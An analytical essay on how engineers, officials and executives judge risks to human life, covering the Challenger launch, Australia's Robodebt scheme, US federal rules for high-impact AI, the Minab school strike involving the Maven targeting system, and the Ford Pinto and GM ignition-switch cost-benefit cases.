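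People who help one person at a time may be less utilitarian than others. *Moral Judgments* compared firefighters and midwives with students, using dilemmas in which one person must die to save more. Both professions were considerably less utilitarian than the students, and midwives almost never found the sacrifice permissible. But students usually also differ from firefighters and midwives in age and education, so the comparison cannot show that the job caused the difference. The doctors in Greene and Ransohoff's study also treat one person at a time, but they answered much like everyone else.

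Professional experience does not guarantee consistency either. *Medical rationing choices of laypeople and clinicians are often illogical* reports that both laypeople and clinicians made choices between patients that conflicted with their own stated preferences.

### Elites and the public in paired experiments

Differences between a few professions are hard to interpret because researchers may be more likely to report surprising ones. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected a broader set of 26 studies that each ran the same experiment on political elites and ordinary people. The elites included politicians, civil servants and military officers. *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) reports that the two groups' responses differed significantly for only 19 of 162 experimental changes, after a correction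 for the large number of tests.

Guntermann and Lenz checked how much Kertzer's result depended on which comparisons he had counted. They excluded 23 comparisons, such as those that used a placebo, and pooled similar ones. The share with a significant difference between elites and the public rose from 12% to 23%, so the two groups still responded alike in most cases.

They were more worried that many of the experiments might not have affected either group. Only 28 of the changes significantly affected the public, and only 30 affected the elites. If neither group pays attention to a question, their responses will look similar even if they think differently. Elites responded differently to 43% of the 28 changes that affected the public. That probably overstates the gap, because experiments where chance exaggerated the public's response are more likely to be among the 28, which tends to make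 elites look less responsive by comparison.

The comparisons most relevant to scope insensitivity are those that tested well-established psychological biases. Guntermann and Lenz's counts imply that elites and the public differed on 5 of these 24 comparisons and on 27 of the other 66, before correction for multiple tests. Officials may therefore resemble the public more closely in their biases than in their other political judgments. *Biased policy professionals* (2019), by Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, studied staff at the World Bank and Britain's development department. Toma and Bell also cite it among the evidence that confirmation bias and the framing of risks can affect policy decisions.

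Where elites' opinions do differ from the public's, the cause may be the demographic makeup of the two groups. Kertzer compared surveys of American foreign policy leaders and the public from 1975 to 2018. Across issues, the correlation between the two groups' views ranged from 0.38 to 0.80, depending on the year. Once he adjusted for demographic characteristics, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.90. Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020) quotes his conclusion that many of the gaps come from "basic compositional differences" and not from expertise. This supports selection over training as the explanation, at least for opinions on foreign policy, although career choice is only one way a group can come to differ from the population.

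Later experiments have also found officials and the public to be much alike. In five experiments by Curtis Bram, local politicians, state legislators and members of the public were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power. Briscese and List (2024), in *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, tested a policy that many US states use, small financial incentives for opening a college savings account. The incentives had no effect in an email campaign to 734,070 Illinois residents. State officials who ran such programs had expected the incentives to work, and the public had been even more optimistic. After learning the result, the two groups had very similar views on how to divide money between expanding the incentives and paying for more evaluations.

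Afterwards, the public still supported using experiments to test policies, but the officials became less keen on it. Training is unlikely to explain why people who run programs would want less evidence about them. The officials' role is a more plausible explanation, because a failed trial could embarrass them but not the public.

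## How do program managers come to accept a risk?

A program manager has to deliver something by a certain date and within a certain budget. When a hazard turns up, the manager can fix it, wait, or sign a form accepting the risk and carry on. The expense of fixing it or waiting appears in the program's accounts immediately, but deaths and injuries often don't, because they may never happen and would affect people outside the program.

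Nobody seems to have measured how managers of AI programs reason when they decide whether to accept a risk. The two best-documented cases, a spacecraft and a welfare scheme, come from outside advanced AI, so their lessons apply to it by analogy. The evidence on current AI programs comes from official documents and conduct.

### Two estimates of the same risk

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, past the rubber O-rings that should have sealed it.

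In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the high figures and managers the low ones. With seven people aboard, the two ends of that range equal 0.07 and 0.00007 expected deaths per flight.

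Some engineers were less pessimistic. For the main engines alone, the manufacturer's engineers estimated the risk of failure at 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers at 1 in 300, and their managers at 1 in 100,000.

The managers could point to 24 flights without a disaster. But if each flight had a 1-in-100 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row would still be 0.99^24, or about 79%. With the managers' estimate, which was a thousand times lower, it would be nearly 100%. The record was therefore only about 1.3 times as likely if the managers were right, which makes it very weak evidence for their estimate. By the time NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, two of its 135 flights had ended in disaster.

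Feynman also described how NASA's standards slipped. On an earlier flight, gas had eroded an O-ring by a third of its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor" of three, although the designers had intended no erosion at all. When turbine blades in the engines cracked, NASA came to count only a completely broken blade as a failure, though aviation regulators counted a crack as one, and by NASA's definition no engine had failed.

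### The night before the launch

The commission's report describes a teleconference on the evening of January 27. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any previous flight. The forecast for that night was well below freezing. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch.

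Thiokol's staff asked for a break to talk privately, during which a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company's managers then recommended launching, over their engineers' objections. The NASA officials who gave the final approval did not know that Thiokol had first advised against launching.

The engineers' case had looked weak because O-rings had suffered damage on a warm flight as well as a cold one. The pattern became clear when the commission later included the flights without damage. All four flights below 65°F had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated in 1989 that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, but about 2% at 60°F. By these estimates, waiting for a 60°F day would have cut the expected deaths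 due to joint failure from about 0.9 to 0.14.

### Did the managers knowingly gamble?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find misconduct when she began researching *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), but she concluded that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules. Engineers first found O-ring damage in 1981. They analyzed it, judged it tolerable and recommended flying again, and the shuttle came back safely. The next damage seemed similar to what the shuttle had already survived, so they accepted that too, and later accepted worse. Each step was small and documented, so nobody ever had to decide to run a large risk. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance.

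Others think the managers knowingly accepted the risk. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their advice "to accommodate a major customer". Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, had warned in writing six months earlier that the joint could cause loss of life. Mulloy had formally barred launches until someone resolved the O-ring problem, then waived the bar for six flights in a row.

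Feynman suggested that the managers who gave low estimates of the shuttle's risk may have exaggerated its safety to protect its funding, or may have sincerely believed their estimates.

Vaughan's account fits the years before the launch better. The same engineers who objected on the night before the launch had approved earlier flights with damaged O-rings, and NASA often postponed launches, including Challenger's the day before. A calculating manager would also have seen that a disaster would harm the program far more than a delay. Her account is weaker for the final night, when Thiokol's managers heard a specific warning about cold and overruled it without any new data, so they knowingly accepted some added risk. They probably didn't think it was anywhere near 13%, since nobody at the teleconference had calculated a probability.

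Everyone involved knew who the crew were, and one of them, the schoolteacher Christa McAuliffe, was famous. So if these managers gave the crew's lives too little weight, it was not because the crew were anonymous. The managers may have cared a great deal about the crew and still been wrong about the risk.

### Robodebt

The officials who ran Australia's Robodebt scheme did not know the people it harmed. From 2015 to 2019, the government used automated calculations to claim that it had overpaid welfare recipients. The software was simple automation, not advanced AI. It divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 to get a fortnightly average.

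Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits. Their annual income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight. Unless they could produce payslips, the system assumed they had earned A$500 in each fortnight on benefits, when they had earned nothing, and could issue a debt. Staff had previously checked about 20,000 cases a year by hand. At its peak, the new system sent about 20,000 letters a week.

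Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland who led a royal commission into the scheme, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in her 2023 report. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the department responsible for welfare policy had advised that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the law. A briefing to the minister, Scott Morrison, in early 2015 stated that the plan would need new legislation, but the version that went to cabinet soon afterwards stated that no new legislation was needed.

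The 2015 budget included expected savings of A$1.7 billion over five years from a package that included the scheme. Holmes found that Kathryn Campbell, who ran the department that proposed the scheme, knew the cabinet document was misleading but stayed silent because the minister wanted the plan and the plan could not deliver the savings without averaging. Holmes also found that Morrison allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the need for legislation had disappeared. Morrison rejected the finding.

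Once the savings were in the budget, admitting the legal problem would have created a shortfall. Officials had several chances to admit it. In 2017 a tribunal member ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, which kept the question away from a court whose ruling would have been binding. In 2018 an outside law firm advised that the method was probably unlawful, and officials left the advice in draft.

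Individual deaths did not stop the scheme either. Rhys Cauzzo, a 28-year-old florist, killed himself in January 2017 while debt collectors were pursuing him, and his mother said publicly that the debts had contributed. Holmes found that Alan Tudge, then the minister for human services, knew of families who blamed the scheme for a relative's suicide but never reviewed whether it should continue. After recipients complained in the press, his office gave journalists information about them. Holmes called this an abuse of power, which Tudge disputed. The case suggests that officials can treat an identified victim as a publicity problem as much as a reason to reconsider.

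The department also told the Senate that 2,030 people had died after receiving a debt notice between July 2016 and October 2018. That number does not measure how many deaths the scheme caused, because some of those people would have died anyway. To estimate that, somebody would have had to compare them with similar people who received no notice, and there is no sign that officials tried.

Lawyers ended the scheme. Legal Aid took the case of Deanna Amato, one of the recipients, to the Federal Court, and in September 2019 the government's solicitor-general advised that averaging alone could not establish a debt. In November the government stopped relying on averaging alone and conceded the case. By then it had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, according to a later court judgment. After refunds and running costs, the government lost more than A$500 million on the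 scheme.

### Who may sign for AI risk in US agencies

Robodebt's officials never had to sign a statement that its likely harms were acceptable. US agencies now require something like such a statement for AI. Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, set out the current rules in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum usually called M-25-21.

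The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before deploying it, an agency must test it and write an assessment of its purpose, expected benefits, costs and possible harms, and of the effects of not using AI. A reviewer at the agency who did not help develop the system then comments on the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.

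Vought wants that official to be at "the lowest appropriate level", and preferably someone accountable for what the AI is meant to achieve. Such a person probably understands the system well, but a manager whose career depends on the system working has a reason to sign, as Thiokol's managers did.

Agencies can avoid some or all of the safeguards in three ways:

| Route | Who decides | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
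| Waiver | The agency's chief AI officer, who cannot delegate the decision | The safeguard would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or unacceptably impede critical operations |
| Pilot | The chief AI officer | The trial is limited in scale and duration, and people can opt out where possible |
| Reclassification | An appropriate agency official, who notifies the chief AI officer in writing | The use does not meet the definition of high-impact |

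The first ground for a waiver is a comparison of one risk with another. Suppose a federal agency had the emergency-call software described earlier, which prevents thirty deaths a year and causes ten. If six months of testing would eliminate the errors, the delay would result in a net ten additional deaths, and the corrected software would then prevent ten more deaths each year. Counting only deaths, the testing would break even after a year of use. A waiver might make sense if the agency planned to replace the software before then.

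Under the second ground, an agency can waive a safeguard because it impedes critical operations, without having to show that the operations save more lives than the safeguard would. The chief AI officer who decides this is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency. Still, the officer must explain each waiver in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year.

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to answer questions about each use of AI, including what benefits they expect and, for deployed high-impact systems, what impacts the system could have. None of the questions is about how many people the system affects, although the survey of 191 federal employees suggests that officials need help to take such numbers into account. Vought also sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk.

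### What agencies disclosed in 2026

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to apply the safeguards to high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the required information for 90 deployed high-impact uses, such as help with reviewing colonoscopies, and had retired or pulled back four others. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its own inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished.

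Formal waivers were rare. The Department of Energy disclosed one, in which its chief AI officer waived the independent review of a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The tool presumably didn't need a waiver, because the department had classified it as not high-impact.

Agencies reclassified uses more often. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that officials across the government decided that 110 uses presumed to be high-impact were not. High-impact uses made up 12% of the roughly 3,600 that agencies disclosed. Many agencies argued that the AI was not a "principal basis" for any decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's policy, said it can be very hard to tell whether a system is a principal basis when it informs a human who then decides.

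Some of these rulings look reasonable, such as the Energy Department's reclassification of two versions of Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant. Others are harder to judge. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported that Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travelers without giving a reason and deleted its earlier description of safeguards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a license-plate tool back to pilot status, which can exempt it from the requirements, though it had been in operation since September 2025.

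These changes resemble NASA's decision to stop counting cracks as failures, because an official can stop a problem from being counted by changing its category. But the inventories don't include officials' reasons for the changes, and a tool's new label may be correct. Outside checks are only beginning. The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses by April, and in September its inspector general told it to classify such uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

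Stopping a system can also do harm. Homeland Security retired a high-impact Coast Guard tool that helped detect people in distress in the water. If the tool worked well and nothing replaced it, some people may drown who would otherwise have lived, and no record of harm from AI will include their deaths.

### The strike on a school in Minab

Vought's rules do not cover AI in national security systems, where a mistake can kill many people at once. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, US missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing mostly children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026), while *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) put the toll at over 170.

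US forces were choosing targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that combines intelligence data and helps plan strikes. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that it helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before. If the share of mistaken targets had stayed the same, there would have been ten times as many mistakes.

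凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) summarizes, in Chinese, American media reports in which US officials described the failures behind the strike on an Iranian primary school. The site had once been military, but satellite images from 2018 showed a soccer field and brightly colored walls. An analyst recorded the change in 2019, in a system that was not connected to the main military database. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it. If both accounts are accurate, those staff were relying on a check that Palantir had not agreed to carry out.

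Reports disagree about how much AI contributed to the strike on the Iranian school. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that Pentagon investigators blamed overreliance on AI, old intelligence and staffing cuts. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people working from outdated information. Both explanations can be true. Without AI, officers might have approved the same target from the same outdated records, but they would have had fewer targets a day and more time to check this one.

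In January 2026, about seven weeks before the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders in a memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. Hegseth made that judgment in advance for the whole military, whereas a civilian agency that wants a waiver must assess the risks of a specific system in its setting. No published evidence connects his memo to the strike.

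The investigators' findings reached Central Command in April, according to a CNN report that Egypt Independent republished. In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release them (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported that the Pentagon would hold them back until after the midterm elections. On October 23, EconoTimes described the inquiry as still unpublished. Until the findings come out, outsiders cannot tell whether any official knowingly accepted the risk that Maven's target records were years out of date.

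## How do company executives weigh risks to life against cost?

US agencies must now explain in writing why they accept the risks of high-impact AI. Company executives often don't, so researchers who study how executives weigh lives against cost rely on surveys and on memos disclosed in lawsuits. The research below covers executives at carmakers and other firms, not AI companies, but its lessons carry over to AI executives. The surveys dealt mostly with money, not lives.

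### Executives and probabilities

March and Shapira (1987), in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, compared the textbook theory of risky choice, in which a manager weighs each possible outcome by its probability, with what executives said they did. They drew mainly on interviews with 50 American and Israeli executives and on a study of 509 executives in the United States and Canada. The executives paid little attention to probability estimates, and most of those interviewed thought only about bad outcomes when they thought about risk.

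Ignoring probability could matter a great deal where lives are at stake. Suppose an accident would kill 100 people. If its probability is 1 in 1,000, the expected deaths are 0.1, and if it is 1 in 100,000, they are 0.001. An executive who thinks only about how bad the accident would be might treat the two cases alike.

March and Shapira also found that executives concentrated on performance targets and felt that risks were more justified when they were about to miss one. An executive who is behind schedule might therefore accept a hazard that they would refuse in a good year. The executives also sharply distinguished taking risks from gambling, because they expected to improve their odds through skill and further work, which a gambler cannot do.

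Shapira, in *Risk Taking* (1995), reported similar attitudes in a survey of 700 managers. They imagined scenarios instead of estimating probabilities, and considered it very important to stay in control. These habits could make managers more careful about disasters, or too confident that they can fix a problem after the product is on sale.

*Characteristics of Risk Taking Executives* (MacCrimmon and Wehrung, 1990) used 13 measures of risk-taking on more than 500 top executives and found that the most successful ones took the most risk. This doesn't show that taking risks made them successful, because companies promote people whose risks paid off, and those whose risks failed are less likely to be in a sample of top executives. The people who decide whether to launch a product may therefore have had unusually good experiences with risk. The study doesn't show whether executives who readily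 risk their company's money are more cautious about risking customers' lives.

### Ford's calculation

The best-known example of a company weighing lives against money is the Ford Pinto, a cheap small car that went on sale in 1970. Its fuel tank sat behind the rear axle and could rupture and catch fire when another car hit the Pinto from behind. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) accused Ford of waiting eight years to fix the tank because a cost-benefit analysis had shown that the changes weren't profitable. The article estimated that between 500 and 900 people had burned to death.

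Mother Jones' *11 vs burn death* (1977) printed figures from an internal memo that Ford's engineers wrote in 1973. The memo estimated that a change costing $11 per vehicle would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and the loss of 2,100 vehicles. It valued a death at $200,000, far below a modern value of a statistical life (VSL). *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) gives a median VSL estimate of $7 million in 2000 dollars. That is about $1.8 million in 1973 dollars, since consumer prices rose about 3.9-fold between 1973 and 2000.

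| | Ford's values | VSL of $1.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| 180 deaths | $36.0 million | $324.0 million |
| 180 serious burns at $67,000 | $12.1 million | $12.1 million |
| 2,100 vehicles at $700 | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| **Total benefit** | **$49.5 million** | **$337.5 million** |
| **Cost of $11 on 12.5 million vehicles** | **$137.5 million** | **$137.5 million** |

With Ford's values, the design change costs nearly three times what it is worth, but with the modern value of a statistical life (VSL), it is worth about two and a half times what it costs. The change breaks even when a life is valued at about $690,000. Americans were poorer in 1973, which would lower the VSL, but it would still be above $1 million even if it fell in full proportion to income.

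However, Ford's engineers could not have looked up this VSL in 1973. The economists Richard Thaler and Sherwin Rosen published one of the first wage-based estimates in 1976, at about $200,000 in 1967 dollars, or $270,000 in 1973 dollars. Their estimate came from unusually dangerous jobs, which probably attract people who mind risk less than most. An analyst who used this estimate would still have reached the same conclusion as Ford.

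### What the memo was really about

The law professor Gary Schwartz challenged the popular story in a 1991 article, "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case". Ford's engineers wrote the memo to estimate the effect of a proposed federal standard on fuel leaks when vehicles roll over. It did not concern rear-end collisions or the Pinto's tank. The 12.5 million vehicles were a year's sales by the whole industry. The engineers wrote the memo a year after the crash that led to the most famous Pinto lawsuit, so it cannot explain the design of the car in that crash.

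Sources disagree about where Ford's memo got its figure of $200,000 for a death. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, traces it to typical court awards for a death. *Posts Tagged 'Ford'*, a page on Overlawyered, a blog critical of American lawsuits, summarizes Schwartz as finding that the figure came from the regulators and that the memo ignored the cost of lawsuits. Schwartz seems to be right about the source, since NHTSA had published a figure of $200,725 in 1972, most of it for lost earnings. If so, Ford was using the government's number to argue with it about a rule, and the memo is weak evidence of how Ford's executives privately valued their customers' lives.

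The popular account, that Ford's memo analyzed moving the Pinto's fuel tank, is hard to correct. Viscusi explains in his law review article that the memo was about rollovers, but he gave the popular account in his 2015 address to the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis.

Schwartz also questioned whether the Pinto was unusually deadly, and Danley (2005) reports his figures in *Polishing up the Pinto*. Each year there were 7.0 fatal accidents with fire per million Pintos on the road, compared with 7.3 for similar small cars and 6.8 for all vehicles. The Pinto's overall death rate was 8.7% below the average for subcompacts in 1975 and 4.7% below it in 1976. But its rate of deaths in rear-end fires was about 22% higher than that of comparable cars (2.74 against 2.24). That comparison is rough because the other cars included the Volkswagen Beetle, which had no fuel tank at the back, and the Pintos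 included some later ones with a safer design.

A buyer choosing between a Pinto and another subcompact in 1975 faced about the same total risk of dying, but a somewhat higher risk of dying in a fire after a rear-end collision, the kind of death juries later heard about. NHTSA counted 27 deaths in such Pinto fires by 1977, far fewer than the magazine's figure of 500.

None of this clears Ford. Viscusi quotes a court ruling about a passenger killed by a fire after a rear-end collision in another Ford car, the Mustang II. According to the ruling, an internal document recommended delaying fuel-system safety measures on all affected cars until 1976, to save $20.9 million compared with introducing them in 1974. This is better evidence of how Ford weighed safety against profit than the rollover memo, because it concerned what Ford itself should do and when. The passage the court quoted gives the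 savings but no estimate of how many people the delay would kill.

Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, went further than Schwartz. After studying original documents and interviewing people involved, they argued that nobody decided to market an unsafe car, and that the Pinto resulted from separate departments doing their routine work. Their account resembles Vaughan's of the Challenger launch, and it is a reason not to assume that a product's dangers reveal how its makers valued lives. Carlson could infer a value for pilots' lives from the ejection capsule only because he could divide its cost by an estimate of how many lives it would save.

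### What jurors make of a risk analysis

In 1972 a driver died and a 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe burns when another car hit their Ford Pinto on a California freeway. A jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and are added to the victims' compensation. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million.

Viscusi thinks cases like Grimshaw's go badly for companies because jurors compare an identified victim with the price of a part. A company that could have saved that person for $11 looks monstrous to them, but it had to decide about every vehicle before anyone knew which ones would crash. On the figures in Ford's memo, $11 per vehicle comes to about $764,000 for each death prevented. Similarly, Frank Easterbrook, a federal judge, argued in a 1990 case about an escalator's emergency stop button that the injured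 passenger appears in court "as a person, not a probability", while jurors never see the people the button protected.

General Motors (GM) had the same trouble with a two-page analysis by one of its engineers, Edward Ivey, who also wrote in 1973 and also valued a life at $200,000. For new cars, the sum was equivalent to 55 deaths spread over a year's output of five million:

55 × $200,000 ÷ 5,000,000 = $2.20 per car

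Ivey concluded in the memo that preventing all fuel-fed fires was worth about $2.20 per new car, though he added that "a human fatality is really beyond value, subjectively". In a 1999 trial over six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu, the plaintiffs' lawyers used the memo alongside evidence that moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59. One juror felt that people were "just like numbers" to the carmaker. The jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which was later cut to about $1 billion.

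Viscusi recalculates the benefit of moving the tank as $77 per car, nine times the $8.59 cost, but he multiplies deaths in 1973 by a value of a statistical life in 2000 prices. Using $1.8 million per life, the equivalent in 1973 prices, the benefit is about $20 per car. The tank was still worth moving if the $8.59 was in prices of the same period, though by a much smaller margin.

Cases that reach a jury are unusual, so Viscusi ran an experiment with 489 adults eligible for jury service. Each read about a carmaker that had not changed an electrical system, though doing so would have prevented ten expected deaths at a cost of $40 million, or $400 per vehicle. People died, and the court had already awarded $800,000 in compensation. Viscusi varied what the company had done beforehand and asked whether it should also pay punitive damages, and how much. *Punitive Damages* (2002) adds two versions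 with about 200 new participants, shown in the last two rows of the table.

| What the company did | Favored punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No risk analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000, the court award | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, NHTSA's VSL | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer, which the company never used | 89% | $3 million |
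| Analysis, with examples of how others had led to safer cars | 76% | $1 million |

The company that used the government's value of a statistical life valued lives almost four times as highly as the one that used court awards, and its median penalty was nearly three times as large. Viscusi's explanation is that jurors wanted to send a message, so they chose a penalty larger than the company's value for a life, and a higher value therefore led to a higher penalty.

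The participants read a short description and decided alone, without lawyers or deliberation. Real juries might well award different amounts, so the figures are more useful for comparing the versions than for predicting a verdict. Explaining what the analysis was for brought the median award back down to the level for a company that had done no analysis.

### Are the jurors making a mistake?

Viscusi attributes the results partly to hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning that it happened. The psychologist Robert MacCoun doubts this in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* (2000). He accepts the results for the sake of argument but points out that every participant knew about the accident, so hindsight alone can't explain why awards differed between versions. Viscusi also had no evidence that people who read about a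 risk analysis thought the accident had been more likely than other participants did.

MacCoun suggests that the jurors may have different values from risk analysts. Many people think it is worse to cause a death knowingly than through carelessness, and a written analysis shows that the company knew of the risk. The law partly reflects this view, since awareness of a hazard is a standard ground for punitive damages.

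This explanation fits the jump from $1 million to $3.5 million when a company does an analysis, but it fits the further jump to $10 million less well, because a company that values lives more highly is showing more concern for them. Viscusi's idea that jurors try to exceed the company's figure explains the second jump better. Showing people the same analysis before any accident would be one way to separate hindsight from values. If they still condemned the company, hindsight could not be the reason.

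Replacing juries with judges might not solve the problem. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi found that state judges made fewer errors about risk than jurors and were less inclined to insist on zero risk. But MacCoun cites two studies that found hindsight bias in professional judges. He also notes that groups, such as juries, are somewhat less prone to it than individuals.

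### General Motors' forbidden words

Companies may stop writing risk analyses if juries punish them for it. Viscusi thinks this happened at GM, whose faulty ignition switches could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving. That cut the engine's power and could stop the airbags from inflating in a crash.

In 2005 a GM manager estimated that a better ignition switch would cost 90 cents per car, plus $400,000 for machinery. In 2007 the company put the cost of a recall at about $100 million. It did not begin one until 2014, when it attributed 13 deaths to the defect. By 2015 the count had reached 124. Viscusi found no sign that anyone at GM had estimated how many deaths a recall would prevent. The lawyer Anton Valukas, who investigated the matter for GM, mentioned no such estimate in his 315-page report.

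A GM memo told staff to avoid certain words in documents, including inflammatory terms such as "deathtrap" and "powder keg", but also "defect", "problem" and "safety". Managers used "GM nod" to mean agreeing to a plan that nobody intended to carry out. In the "GM salute", people in a meeting crossed their arms and pointed at others to show who was responsible.

Viscusi argues that a proper analysis would have favored a recall, since 13 lives at $9.1 million each come to $118 million. At that value, the recall would have been worth its cost if it prevented 11 deaths. But $9.1 million was the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life in 2013. In 2007 the department used about $3 million, so an analyst at the time would have needed to expect a recall to prevent at least 34 deaths. A recall in 2007 also couldn't have saved the people who had already died. The later count of 124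 deaths makes the case for a recall much stronger, but nobody had that number in 2007. Regardless of a recall's cost, GM was legally required to report a safety defect within five days of identifying it.

Viscusi admits that nobody has shown that fear of lawsuits produced GM's habits. The list of words is good evidence that the company worried about how its documents would look to outsiders, but weaker evidence that this worry prevented a risk analysis. Valukas found that GM's engineers took years to understand that the switch could disable the airbags. They classed the fault as a matter of "convenience", and while they saw it that way they had no reason to estimate deaths. Schwartz also believed that juries made companies hesitant to weigh risk against cost, but a convincing test would have to compare firms that face punitive damages with similar firms that don't.

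### Legal protection for a sound analysis

Viscusi proposes a safe harbor, a rule that protects a company from legal penalties if it meets certain conditions. The company would have to follow the methods that federal agencies use to assess regulations, including the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life (VSL). If a safety feature failed the benefit-cost test, the company could show the analysis to the jury in its defense, but the plaintiff could not introduce it separately. If the feature passed and the company left it out, the analysis would have no protection. In a stronger version, companies would file their analyses with the department for approval. A company that then adopted every feature that passed could use this as a defense against negligence claims.

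The proposal would give executives a reason to find out how many people a product might kill and stop them from valuing a life at as little as $200,000. I think its main weakness is that the company would still supply the other numbers. A carmaker could accept a VSL of $1.8 million and still reject a $137.5 million change by predicting 60 deaths instead of 180. NASA's estimates of the shuttle's risk differed a thousandfold, so a company would have plenty of room to choose a convenient number. The stronger version, in which an agency checks the analysis, therefore looks better than the basic one, provided the agency has the staff and data to do it.

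The protection also works better for a new design than for a product already in use. Before a launch, a company that discovers a worthwhile feature can include it. After a company has sold a million cars, an analysis may show that it should pay for a recall. The written analysis becomes dangerous to the company if executives refuse, so they may still prefer not to have it done.

Viscusi justifies the value of a statistical life (VSL) as what well-informed customers would pay for a safer car, so his argument, like Sunstein's, is weaker when the risk falls on people who aren't customers. An AI developer can endanger people who have never used its product, and there is much less experience to draw on when estimating how many of them would die.

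### Biased advice to strangers

Unlike jurors, who see the victim after an accident, executives usually decide before one happens, when they often also stand to gain from a low estimate of the risk. In *More Affected = More Neglected*, Sah and Loewenstein (2011) studied a simple version of this situation, in which people could earn money by giving bad advice.

Each adviser saw a grid of 900 dots, 455 of them filled in, and told another participant, the "estimator", how many were filled. Estimators saw only nine of the dots and earned a $5 voucher if they came within ten of the right answer. Some advisers earned the same $5 for an accurate estimate. Others had a conflict of interest, earning $5 if the estimator guessed too high and $10 if the guess was at least 100 too high.

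In the first experiment, with 171 people from Pittsburgh, advisers with a conflict suggested 546 on average, and those without one suggested 477. Conflicted advisers who knew the estimator's first name and age suggested 523, compared with 573 for those who didn't (p = .03). The broader test of whether knowing these details mattered more when advisers had a conflict was not significant (p = .23).

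The second experiment gave all 160 student participants a conflict of interest and varied the number of people they advised. Participants' pay depended on only one of those people, chosen at random, so they earned no more by misleading five people than by misleading one.

| Who received the advice | Average advice | Adviser's own best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One named person | 496 | 451 |
| One unnamed person | 573 | 492 |
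| Five named people | 592 | 516 |
| Five unnamed people | 588 | 501 |

The correct answer was 455, so advisers exaggerated by 41 dots when advising one named person and by about 135 when advising a group. Naming the group's members made no difference. The right-hand column shows the estimates advisers gave later, when nobody else would use them and accuracy earned a $2 bonus. Those who had advised a group still guessed too high. They may have come to believe their own advice or wanted to look consistent.

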